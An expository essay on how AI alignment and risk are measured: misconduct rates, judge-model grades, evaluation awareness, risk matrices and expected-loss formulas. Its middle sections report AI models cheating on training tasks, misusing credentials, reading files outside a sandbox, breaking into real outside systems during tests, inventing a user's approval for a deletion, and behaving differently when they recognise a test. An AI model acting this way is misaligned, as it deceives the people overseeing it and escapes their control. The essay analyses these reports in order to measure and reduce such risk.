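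A model may not act on its stated preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94 per cent of seven models' choices on new pairs. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time, so they could have improved their work. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and the experiment measured only the quality of their writing. Still, a high correlation between a person's utilities and a model's stated ones is weak evidence that the model will act as the person wishes.

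### Whose preferences count

One objection is that people want different things, so no system can be aligned without qualification. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model simulate American politicians and fitted utilities to their choices. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. A system that matched the simulated Sanders perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.13 with the simulated Trump, and no compromise could correlate above about 0.75 with both.

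Alignment, like speed, can be measured only relative to something, so a score must name the person or group it refers to (the principal). Groups are harder because their members' utilities have no common unit. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 would supply one, but that is a moral decision about whose strong preferences count for how much. Mazeika and colleagues instead used votes, which need no common unit. Training a small model on the votes of simulated citizens raised its agreement with their majority from 73 to 91 per cent. But majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, just as majorities of benchmarks can rank systems in a cycle. If one system agrees more closely than another with every member of a group, it is better aligned with the group however one weighs the members.

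### Breaches that nothing offsets

Another objection is that some acts are so bad that no amount of good conduct makes up for them. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one drive in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above a car that stays parked. Making the return for a crash more negative only lowers the crash risk at which staying parked becomes the better choice. That risk is one in six at −50 and about one in 100,000 at −1,000,000. Someone who would refuse any risk of a crash, however small, violates the continuity condition, and no real-valued utility function can represent their preferences. Alexander's series of surgical errors, described earlier, raises a similar problem.

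One reply is that few people have such preferences. They drive to work even though they might kill somebody, which suggests that they give a fatal crash a very large but finite negative value. That seems right for most harms, but very large values make the measures of agreement less useful. If we add an outcome that the person and both systems value at −1,000,000, the correlation with the person's values is almost exactly 1 for both System A and System B, so we can no longer tell from it that System B would delete the test.

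A single number can't represent the preferences of someone who does rule out a breach absolutely, but two numbers can. We can rank systems by their chance of a breach and use ordinary utility only to break ties, much as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. But ties almost never happen, and even a difference of one in a trillion in the chance of a crash would outweigh any difference in how well two cars drive. A more practical rule sets a limit on the chance of a breach and compares utilities only among the systems that stay within it. We have to choose the limit by judgement, because no utility scale supplies it, and applying it requires a separate estimate of how often each system commits the breach.

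## Alignment as observed conduct: rates and graded scores

Anyone who sets a limit on the chance of a breach has to estimate how often a system commits one. AI companies either count how often a model misbehaves or have another model grade its conduct. Counts support much more arithmetic than grades do.

### Rates and the situations behind them

A misconduct rate is the share of cases in which a model does something wrong, so it is on an absolute scale. Anthropic measured how often its models were rewarded for cheating in training, for example by finding the answers to a coding task outside the task's files. On one large family of coding tasks, earlier Claude models were rewarded for cheating in 0.12 to 0.44 per cent of training episodes, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 0.06 per cent. We can therefore meaningfully say that Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully about half as often on those tasks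 as the earlier model with the lowest rate.

On the tasks it shared with the most recent models, Mythos 5.1 tried to cheat least often, but not half as often as the others. Attempts appeared in roughly 20 to 28 per cent of episodes, and its rate was about 70 per cent of the highest. The rate of successful cheating also depends on how many loopholes the tasks contain, and closing a loophole lowers it without changing the model.

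Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided which episodes counted as cheating, and its mistakes can distort the ratio. If it wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of honest episodes, true rates of 0.01 and 0.07 per cent would appear as 0.06 and 0.12, and a sevenfold difference would look twofold. When the false-alarm rate is unknown, the scale's zero is unknown too, as it is for prediction loss when the floor is unknown.

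The choice of situations can matter far more. On a fixed set of training tasks, Anthropic never caught Mythos 5.1 misusing passwords or other credentials. Over the model's full mix of training tasks, the rate was 0.43 per cent. When testers gave the model a login screen but no password, it tried to guess one every time, as did all the other Claude models they tested.

Which of two models looks better can also depend on the situations in which they are observed. Some tasks can be completed only if the model breaks out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it is supposed to work, and these tasks give models an incentive to break out. The table gives invented misconduct rates for two models.

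| | Ordinary tasks | Impossible tasks | Overall, if 10% are impossible | Overall, if 50% are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Model B | 2% | 4% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

Model A looks better if fewer than one task in seven is impossible, and model B looks better if more are. Comparing models tested on different mixes is even more misleading. A model with rates of 2 and 12 per cent is worse than A on both kinds of task, but it would look better with 3.0 per cent on the first mix than A would with 5.5 per cent on the second.

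The ranking of real models can also change with the attacker. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a file or web page. Anthropic reports results for two automated attackers that each made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The weaker attacker succeeded in 9.3 per cent of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, and in 2.7 per cent against Claude Opus 5. The stronger attacker succeeded in 57 per cent against Fable 5.1 and 91 per cent against Opus 5.

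Much of this reversal comes from the safeguards, which send the older Opus 4.8 requests that look like hacking. That model answered 95 per cent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the first test and about 64 per cent in the second. The rates are accurate for the product a customer would use, but they aren't rates for a single model.

The ranking can even depend on what counts as one case. In a similar test of computer use, attacks succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5. But the successes against Fable 5.1 came from two scenarios and those against Opus 5 from only one. (Numbers this small could easily be luck.)

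### When a test finds no misconduct

Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 of the stronger attacker's requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so the upper bound on the rate at the 95 per cent level is about 3/n. For 2,826 attempts the bound is about 0.11 per cent, or 1 in 940. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests in the weaker attacker's test, also with no successful attacks, which gives a bound of 0.8 per cent. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million attempts with no successes.

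Even these bounds are optimistic, because the attempts came from only 40 scenarios and attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did so, there would be at most 40 independent trials, and the bound would be about 7 per cent. The safeguards had also diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, so the bound doesn't cover those.

Testers can also overlook misconduct. One of Anthropic's outside partners noticed that, in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had exploited a flaw to read files outside its sandbox. The partner had missed the same behavior in the earlier Fable 5 until it searched its records.

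A very low rate may mean only that most cases offered no opportunity for misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed possible signs of internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

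### Models that recognise tests

A bound from tests applies to ordinary use only if models behave the same way in both. Internal signs linking a model's recognition of a test to a choice it made appeared in 32 per cent of audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic figures collected by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

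Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 430 of 1,000 tests. Only the other 570 are informative, so if testers see no misconduct, the upper bound on the misconduct rate rises slightly, from 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. But if the model recognises every test that offers a serious temptation, even a million clean results put no upper bound on how often it would misbehave when faced with such temptations in ordinary use.

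Recognising a test could also make conduct worse. In the four break-ins, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and a model that believes this has less reason to be careful. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect for Mythos 5.2. There is some evidence from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in which some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test recognition. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agrees with the company that test recognition wasn't yet distorting the results much. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce test recognition by making simulated scenarios more realistic.

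### Grades from a judge model

Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. One AI model, the auditor, simulates users and software tools to see how the model under test behaves. Another, the judge, grades the transcripts for traits such as deception and flattery. Anthropic's diagram of the tool shows grades from 0 to 1. Petri works on any company's language models, and its first release included results for 14 of them. A companion tool, Bloom, produces rates instead. Anthropic designed it to measure how often one kind of behaviour occurs across many generated scenarios.

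The audit of Mythos 5.1 was larger, with about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenario descriptions. The judge, Mythos 5, graded each session on several dozen traits, with a maximum of 10 for each. Anthropic published the mean grade for each trait with a 95 per cent interval. On "misaligned behavior", a catch-all trait, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. In July, Anthropic had called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit. By late September, Claude Opus 5.5 had taken its place. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it had the best audit scores of any model so far.

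These comparisons don't extend to every kind of conduct. In separate tests of coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished a task.

The size of a mean grade is hard to interpret because the judge grades nearly every transcript on every trait, even checking a conversation about personal finance for harmful sexual content. Suppose two models average 3 and 2 on the transcripts where a trait could show up. If there are nine irrelevant transcripts, each graded 1, for every relevant one, the overall means are 1.2 and 1.1, and the ratio between them falls from 1.5 to 1.09. For this reason, Anthropic says that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

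Even then, comparing means requires equal steps between grades, as it did with the examiner's grades. A model with nine 1s and a 10 has a lower mean than one with ten 2s, but it is better behaved only if going from 1 to 10 is less than ten times as bad as going from 1 to 2. Written descriptions of the grades can make equal steps less plausible. On the 10-point scale Anthropic uses for test recognition, grades of 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that recognition didn't affect what the model did, while 6 or more means that recognition shaped a choice. The step from 5 to 6 is therefore a difference in kind. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts graded 6 or higher, which is a rate and doesn't require averaging the grades.

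In *Analyzing Ordinal Data with Metric Models* (2018), Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke examined the practice of averaging ratings. Every article they found in a survey of leading psychology journals treated the steps between ratings as equal. They showed that this can make groups appear to differ when they don't, hide real differences, and even reverse the order of two groups.

Mean grades can rank two models in the wrong order when the lowest grade covers a wide range of conduct. Suppose badness varies along a hidden scale, and a judge gives a 1 to everything below 1.5, a 2 to everything from 1.5 to 2.5, and so on up to a 5 for everything above 4.5. Model A's conduct follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, while model B's has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Model A behaves better on average, but its mean grade is worse, at 1.70 compared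 with 1.02 for B. A's best conduct can't get a grade below 1 to offset the high grades given to its worst conduct.

Liddell and Kruschke recommend a statistical model that estimates the hidden averages, the spreads and the judge's cut-offs together. It handles this example correctly, but the intervals on its scale come from the assumed bell curve, as they do on some latent ability scales. The hidden average may also be the wrong measure to compare. If excellent conduct doesn't make up for a disaster, model A is the more dangerous one despite its better average.

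### Comparisons that survive any relabelling

Statisticians say one model dominates another if, for every grade above the lowest, a larger share of its transcripts score at or above that grade. As with school test scores, the dominant model has the higher mean however the grades are numbered, as long as their order is kept. This is because the mean equals the lowest grade plus, for each step up the scale, the size of the step multiplied by the share of transcripts that reach it.

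| | Graded 4 or more | Graded 7 or more | Graded 10 | Mean | Mean if 10 is relabelled 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1.78 | 1.98 |
| Model B | 30% | 8% | 2% | 2.20 | 2.60 |
| Model C | 10% | 4% | 3% | 1.51 | 2.11 |

In this invented example, the judge gives only 1, 4, 7 or 10. Model A has a smaller share than B in all three columns, so A is better behaved than B however anyone spaces the grades. Model C has the best mean but also the most 10s, and relabelling 10 as 30 puts it behind A.

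Whether one model dominates another often depends on the highest grades, which are also the rarest. If 3 of one model's 4,100 transcripts get a 10 and 5 of the other model's 4,100 do, chance could easily account for the difference. A table of how many transcripts received each grade would show whether the two distributions cross, which a mean with a confidence interval can't.

Dominance also depends on using the same judge and scenarios. A judge that is equally lenient towards all Claude models won't change their order, but it could favour them over another company's models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. This matters if Mythos 5.1 becomes the judge in later audits.

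### Safety scores and capability

A model may get a better safety score just because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested this by combining standard benchmarks into one capability score and comparing it with safety benchmarks across dozens of models. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, at roughly 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. These are rank correlations, so they use only the order of the models' scores, not the size of the gaps between them.

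A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability, since more capable models might really behave better. But developers could then raise the score by training a stronger model, without doing any safety research. A low correlation isn't evidence of quality, as *Safetywashing* acknowledges. Random scores would have a correlation of about zero with capability.

Newer tests try to separate honesty from capability. In 2025, several of the same researchers published MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it believes. Larger models knew more facts, but they weren't more honest. Similarly, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable but less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. On factual questions, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A score that subtracts wrong answers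 from right ones would combine what a model knows with its willingness to guess.

Mythos 5.1 is stronger than Opus 5 at almost all of the hacking tests Anthropic reports but did slightly worse on the automated audit, so audit scores don't simply follow capability either. Capability could still improve audit scores by helping models recognise tests, but this is unlikely to explain Opus 5's lead, because test recognition affected slightly fewer of its transcripts (32 per cent, against 35 for Mythos 5.1).

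### Counting incidents of different severity

In April, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially all available measures, but judged the risk from misalignment to be higher than for earlier models, though still very low. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and a misconduct rate doesn't measure how much damage each incident does.

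Counting incidents without regard to severity gives them all the same weight. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, one incident involved a wrong web address. In another, the model made up a quotation from the user giving the approval it needed to delete something. If one model has ten minor incidents in a million uses and another has one minor and one serious incident in the same number, the second looks five times as safe by a plain count. But it is worse than the first if a serious incident is more than nine times as bad as a minor one.

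One model dominates another if it has fewer incidents at or above each level of severity. It then ranks better under any weights that increase with severity, so comparing the two doesn't require choosing specific weights.

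## Risk as probability times harm

Once each level of severity has a weight, a system's incidents add up to a single number. Safety engineers do a similar calculation for possible future accidents. They multiply the probability of each kind of accident by the harm it would do, then add the results to get the expected loss. Probability is on an absolute scale, and deaths and money lost are on ratio scales, so the multiplication is valid wherever someone can estimate both factors.

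*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a US aviation limit under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Suppose a fleet flies 40 million hours a year, an autopilot fault causes crashes at exactly that limit, and each crash kills all 150 people aboard. The fault causes 0.04 crashes a year, or one every 25 years, and an average of 0.04 × 150 = 6 deaths a year. Suppose also that a badly designed cargo door kills one ground worker every 10 million flight-hours, or 4 a year. The autopilot fault is then 1.5 times as deadly as the door, and together they kill 10 people a year. Fixing the door would save 4 lives a year and halving the rate of the autopilot fault would save 3, so fixing the door is the better repair. Counting deaths per decade would multiply every death count by ten without changing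 these comparisons.

If risk is measured in expected deaths, one crash that kills 150 people counts the same as 150 accidents that kill one person each. Someone who thinks the crash is worse, perhaps because it would also shut down the airline, needs a scale for how bad each outcome is, not just a count of deaths.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations lack such figures and sort risks into categories instead. They often use a risk matrix, such as this invented one for accidents over the working life of a mine.

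| | Minor (under 10 deaths) | Moderate (10 to 99) | Major (100 to 999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely** (50% or more) | Medium | High | High |
| **Possible** (10% to 50%) | Low | Medium | High |
| **Unlikely** (under 10%) | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose a flood has a 9 per cent chance of killing 90 miners, and a roof fall has a 55 per cent chance of killing 12. Both harms count as moderate, but the flood is unlikely and the roof fall is likely, so the flood gets a Low risk rating and the roof fall gets a High one. Yet the flood has the higher expected loss, at 8.1 deaths compared with 6.6 for the roof fall.

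One rating can also cover very different risks. A 1 in 100,000 chance of 100 deaths and a 9 per cent chance of 900 deaths are both rated Medium, although their expected losses are 0.001 and 81 deaths.

The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that such faults are typical of risk matrices (summarised in Talbot 2018). Matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and they can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When the more probable hazards are less severe, a matrix can do worse than chance.

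A simpler matrix shows how that is possible. It rates a hazard Low if its probability is under 50 per cent and it would kill fewer than 50 people, Medium if only one of these is true, and High if neither is. Among hazards whose probability in per cent and death toll add up to 75, a 40 per cent chance of 35 deaths is Low, with an expected loss of 14 deaths, and a 60 per cent chance of 15 deaths is Medium, with an expected loss of 9. Every Low hazard in this group has an expected loss above 12.5 deaths and every Medium one has 12.5 or less, so the matrix puts every pair of a Low and a Medium hazard in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get half of them right. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is quite common, because many situations mix frequent small risks with rare large ones.

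Cox's minimum requirement for a risk matrix, weak consistency, is that every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one. The mine's matrix fails this requirement, but would meet it if the boundary between "unlikely" and "possible" moved from 10 to 5 per cent. Every High risk would then have an expected loss of at least 5 deaths, and every Low risk would have less. A Medium risk could still be larger than some High risks, since a 4 per cent chance of 900 deaths is Medium but has an expected loss of 36. Finding the right boundary also requires the numbers that the categories were meant to replace.

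Talbot still thinks matrices are useful for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting complicated data concisely. That seems right when the risks differ greatly or when the aim is to start a discussion. For example, two engineers who put the same flood in different cells can discuss why they disagree. Matrices become a problem when a manager uses their colors to set priorities for the safety budget.

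### Risk priority numbers

Engineers who look for ways a product could fail often rate each possible failure in categories from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect in advance. They then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) describes how companies calculate it for several problems and work on the one with the highest number.

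Suppose a car's brakes could fail without warning (severity 10, occurrence 2, detection 5) and its paint often peels (severity 2, occurrence 10, detection 5). Multiplying the three ratings gives both problems a risk priority number of 100. A risk priority number of 60 can come from 24 different sets of ratings, with severities from 1 to 10.

An article in the trade magazine Quality Digest calls the multiplication invalid because the ratings only express order. The order of the products depends on how someone numbered the categories. A fault rated 8 for severity and 2 for occurrence gets a lower product than one rated 3 and 6, if both are equally hard to detect. But suppose each step of severity stands for three times the harm and each step of occurrence for twice the frequency. The first fault then has about 15 times the expected harm of the second.

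The car industry has a newer method that avoids multiplying. According to the software vendor Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, engineers look up the three ratings together in a table of priorities, so a low rating elsewhere can't cancel out a high severity. The table still depends on its designers' judgement, but they had to decide how urgent a rare brake failure is instead of leaving that to a formula.

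### Risk in EU law and company policies

According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the EU's AI Act defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" and its severity. This definition doesn't require multiplying the two, so a risk matrix fits it as well as an expected loss does.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, is similarly broad. Companies that sign it estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. They may report a risk score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry such as an unlikely event with a high impact, or a probability distribution. They may also pair a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Even this format can give only a wide range for the expected loss, since a 1 to 10 per cent chance of €1 million to €10 million in damage means an expected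 loss of anywhere from €10,000 to €1 million.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls risk modelling and estimation a major advance over what companies do now. That is fair for the modelling, which must trace the steps from a model to the harm. But companies can give their estimates in words alone. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, they normally sort their models into tiers defined by capabilities, and they don't have to include risk estimates in the tiers.

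Company frameworks already work this way. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has two tiers. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in its model Astra, based on internal tests and expert assessments. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* made Astra the first model in the Critical tier. (In between, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported, the company had begun to rewrite the framework.)

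The Critical tier is worse than the High tier, but the definitions don't specify how much worse. The tiers differ in kind, much like the steps in Michell's account of mental ability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, each described mostly in words and matched with protective measures. Two of them can be ordered, because helping people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons ranks below replacing the rare specialists who could develop new ones. The other two concern sabotage by misaligned AI and the automation of research, and have no obvious place in that order. Earlier versions of the policy gave the required protections numbers, called AI Safety Levels, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, but those numbers were also ranks.

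Ranks are enough for a rule such as "add these safeguards before releasing a model in this tier". But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* argues that capability is only a proxy for risk, because risk also depends on circumstances such as who might attack. If ten criminal groups have access to a model today and a thousand do next year, its tier stays the same, but the expected loss could rise a hundredfold.

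The same paper warns about marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Companies choose different baselines, including their own previous model, so a marginal risk of zero can mean very different amounts of danger. If ten models in a row each add 10 per cent to the previous model's risk, each increase looks small, but the total risk ends up 2.6 times as high.

### From benchmark scores to expected losses

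Some researchers try to estimate the risk itself. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot based on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. Cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy working malware with a model that could solve a given exercise but nothing harder. Professional forecasters put the chance without AI at 25 per cent. The experts raised it to 30 to 35 per cent for the models of the time, and to 40 to 65 per cent for a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

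The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates diverged. For the second-hardest exercise, the final estimates were 55 to 60 per cent in one group and 33 per cent in the other, so the groups differed about fourfold in how much they thought AI would add. One expert moved from 40 to 55 per cent after talking to the rest of the group. Everybody had the same information about the exercises, but the groups disagreed about how closely the hard ones resembled real attacks, and more benchmark results of this kind wouldn't settle that disagreement. The more worried group thought the hard exercises came close to real malware development, while the other group thought real attacks were much messier than isolated puzzles.

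A larger project followed in December. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates an expected yearly loss in dollars as

attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per attack

If 100 attackers each make 20 attacks a year, 5 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. These factors can be multiplied because each has a true zero and a fixed meaning. The uncertainty is in their values, which the researchers estimated from past data for a world without AI and from expert judgement for a world with it. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. For all nine risk models,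 the researchers also had a language model play five different experts.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the loss fell, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large effect. For small-company ransomware, the human experts' estimate of how much AI multiplied the loss was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. The two groups' probabilities were within 6 per cent of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. If the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage were all 70 per cent lower, their product would be 37 times lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures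 for decisions, which seems wise. The models are more useful for finding which factor people disagree about.

### Surveys of catastrophic risk

Estimates for whole categories of AI risk are rougher still. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm for the years up to 2030. The researchers then numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tied at 3.49, although the experts gave them a 21.5 and a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. (The uncertainty ranges for those two percentages overlap.)

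The average leaves out so much because the levels differ greatly in size. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" harm means up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" harm means more than a million. Suppose one risk is certain to cause severe harm, with 10,000 deaths, and another will cause either substantial harm, with 50 deaths, or catastrophic harm, with 2 million, with a 50% chance of each. Both risks have the same average on the numbered scale, but the second has 100 times the expected deaths. The chance of a catastrophe is more informative than the average because it doesn't require numbering the levels.

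The experts put that chance above 5 per cent for every risk, but estimates from earlier forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Much of the gap may come from definitions, because the tournaments counted only far larger disasters, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one of them.

When experts really do disagree this much, the method of combining their answers matters almost as much as the answers. If one expert gives a probability of 10 per cent and another gives 0.01 per cent, the ordinary average is about 5 per cent and the geometric mean is about 0.3 per cent. For a disaster that would kill a million people, the ordinary average gives about 50,000 expected deaths and the geometric mean about 3,200. The ordinary average is right for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the correct figure, but it would hardly change if the lower estimate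 were one in a billion instead of 0.01 per cent.

### Heavy tails

An expected loss can also be unstable when everyone agrees, if the losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but still frequent enough to dominate the average. In the model of ransomware against small companies, the human experts' estimates were so lopsided that more than three-quarters of the simulated values lay below the mean, and the tail grew heavier as AI became more capable.

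Suppose every attack costs at least $1 million, and the chance that an attack costs more than $x million is 1/xᵃ. The tail is heavier when a is lower. The mean cost is a/(a − 1) million dollars when a is above 1.

| a | Median loss | Chance of losing over $100 million | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | 0.1% | $3 million |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | 0.6% | $11 million |
| 1.01 | $2.0 million | 0.95% | $101 million |
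| 1 | $2.0 million | 1% | Infinite |

When a is 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. Losses between $1 million and $10 million then add $2.3 million to the mean, losses between $10 million and $100 million add another $2.3 million, and so on without end.

Real losses have a limit, because an attack can't destroy more than there is, but the mean then depends on that limit. If a is 1, the mean is about $8 million with a limit of $1 billion and about $19 million with a limit of $100 trillion. Past records are little help in estimating it. If a is 1.1, the average of 100 attacks is more likely than not to be less than half the true mean, because the few enormous attacks that account for much of the mean usually haven't happened yet. The median and the chance of a loss above $100 million are much steadier, so claims about them are safer than claims about the mean.

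### Harms without a common unit

Calculating expected loss also requires measuring every harm in the same unit. Murray and colleagues use dollars, and leave out deaths and psychological harm for simplicity. In the expert survey, an event qualified as a catastrophe if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Treating these thresholds as equivalent values a life at $100,000, while US regulators typically use more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong in the same category as 100 million deaths instead of one million.

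Some harms are harder to convert to a common scale. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that the AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which bring in a qualitative view. People could lose control of AI systems without anybody dying at first. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, but many people think it would also be bad because nobody would live afterwards. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. Counting only the living, the pandemic is the larger risk, with 100,000 expected deaths to 80,000. If the loss of future generations makes extinction even twice as bad as its death toll, extinction is the larger risk, and better data on either event wouldn't settle whether to count that loss.

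Several comparisons don't need that exchange rate. If a safeguard halves the chance of extinction and changes nothing else, it halves the expected loss from extinction, whatever finite value people assign to that loss. Comparing systems by dominance, as with incidents of different severity, also works if people agree which harms are worse.

A limit on probability doesn't require a unit of harm. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies can't yet show that they meet such a limit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. But a limit can sometimes settle a decision when the estimates are poor. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a fatal accident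 at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 5,000, their estimates differ by a factor of fifty, but both exceed the British limit of 1 in 10,000.

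## Formulas that multiply capability by alignment

Some people calculate an AI system's danger as its capability multiplied by its misalignment, following the pattern of an expected loss. The product is an ordinary expected loss if misalignment means the probability that the system turns against its users and capability means the cost of the damage it would then do. But alignment scores and capability indices are meant to measure attributes of the system, not a probability and a sum of money. Multiplying those attributes requires evidence that they combine by multiplication.

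### Mnemonics and calculations

None of the published equations below multiplies capability by alignment directly. The closest comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, who give a "notional" equation for the risk from a particular hazard:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

They explain that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". A chemical company can make leaks less risky by using safer chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). For AI, alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness research reduces vulnerability. The equation has no separate term for capability. It is a checklist of ways to reduce risk and can be used without numbers.

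Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide the product by people's ability to cope, and infer that the risk of a permanent catastrophe is infinite because nobody could recover from one. If we treat the formula as arithmetic, a safeguard that halved the hazard would still leave the risk infinite, so the formula wouldn't show any improvement.

Reliability can be measured on a scale that supports calculation. A system that works with probability p has k "nines", where k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 99 per cent is two nines and 99.99 per cent is four. The chance of failure is then 10⁻ᵏ. Safety is an exponent in this formula, but the usual problem with units doesn't arise, because the base is a pure number and zero nines means certain failure. If a system becomes able to do ten times as much damage, one more nine keeps the expected loss the same.

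*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes systems by their capability, autonomy, external access, persistence and strategic competence, but doesn't calculate with them. It warns that placing these properties between 0 and 1 would give "a schematic normalization, not a shared empirical scale".

Other equations are meant for calculation. *The Missing Variable* (2025) reproduces one that Hendrycks published in 2024. The equation multiplies each hazard's probability, severity, exposure and vulnerability, then adds the results across hazards. As in the cyberattack models described earlier, this works if every factor has a true zero and a fixed meaning. For a chemical leak, exposure could be the number of people living nearby, vulnerability the share of them who would be injured, and severity the cost of each injury.

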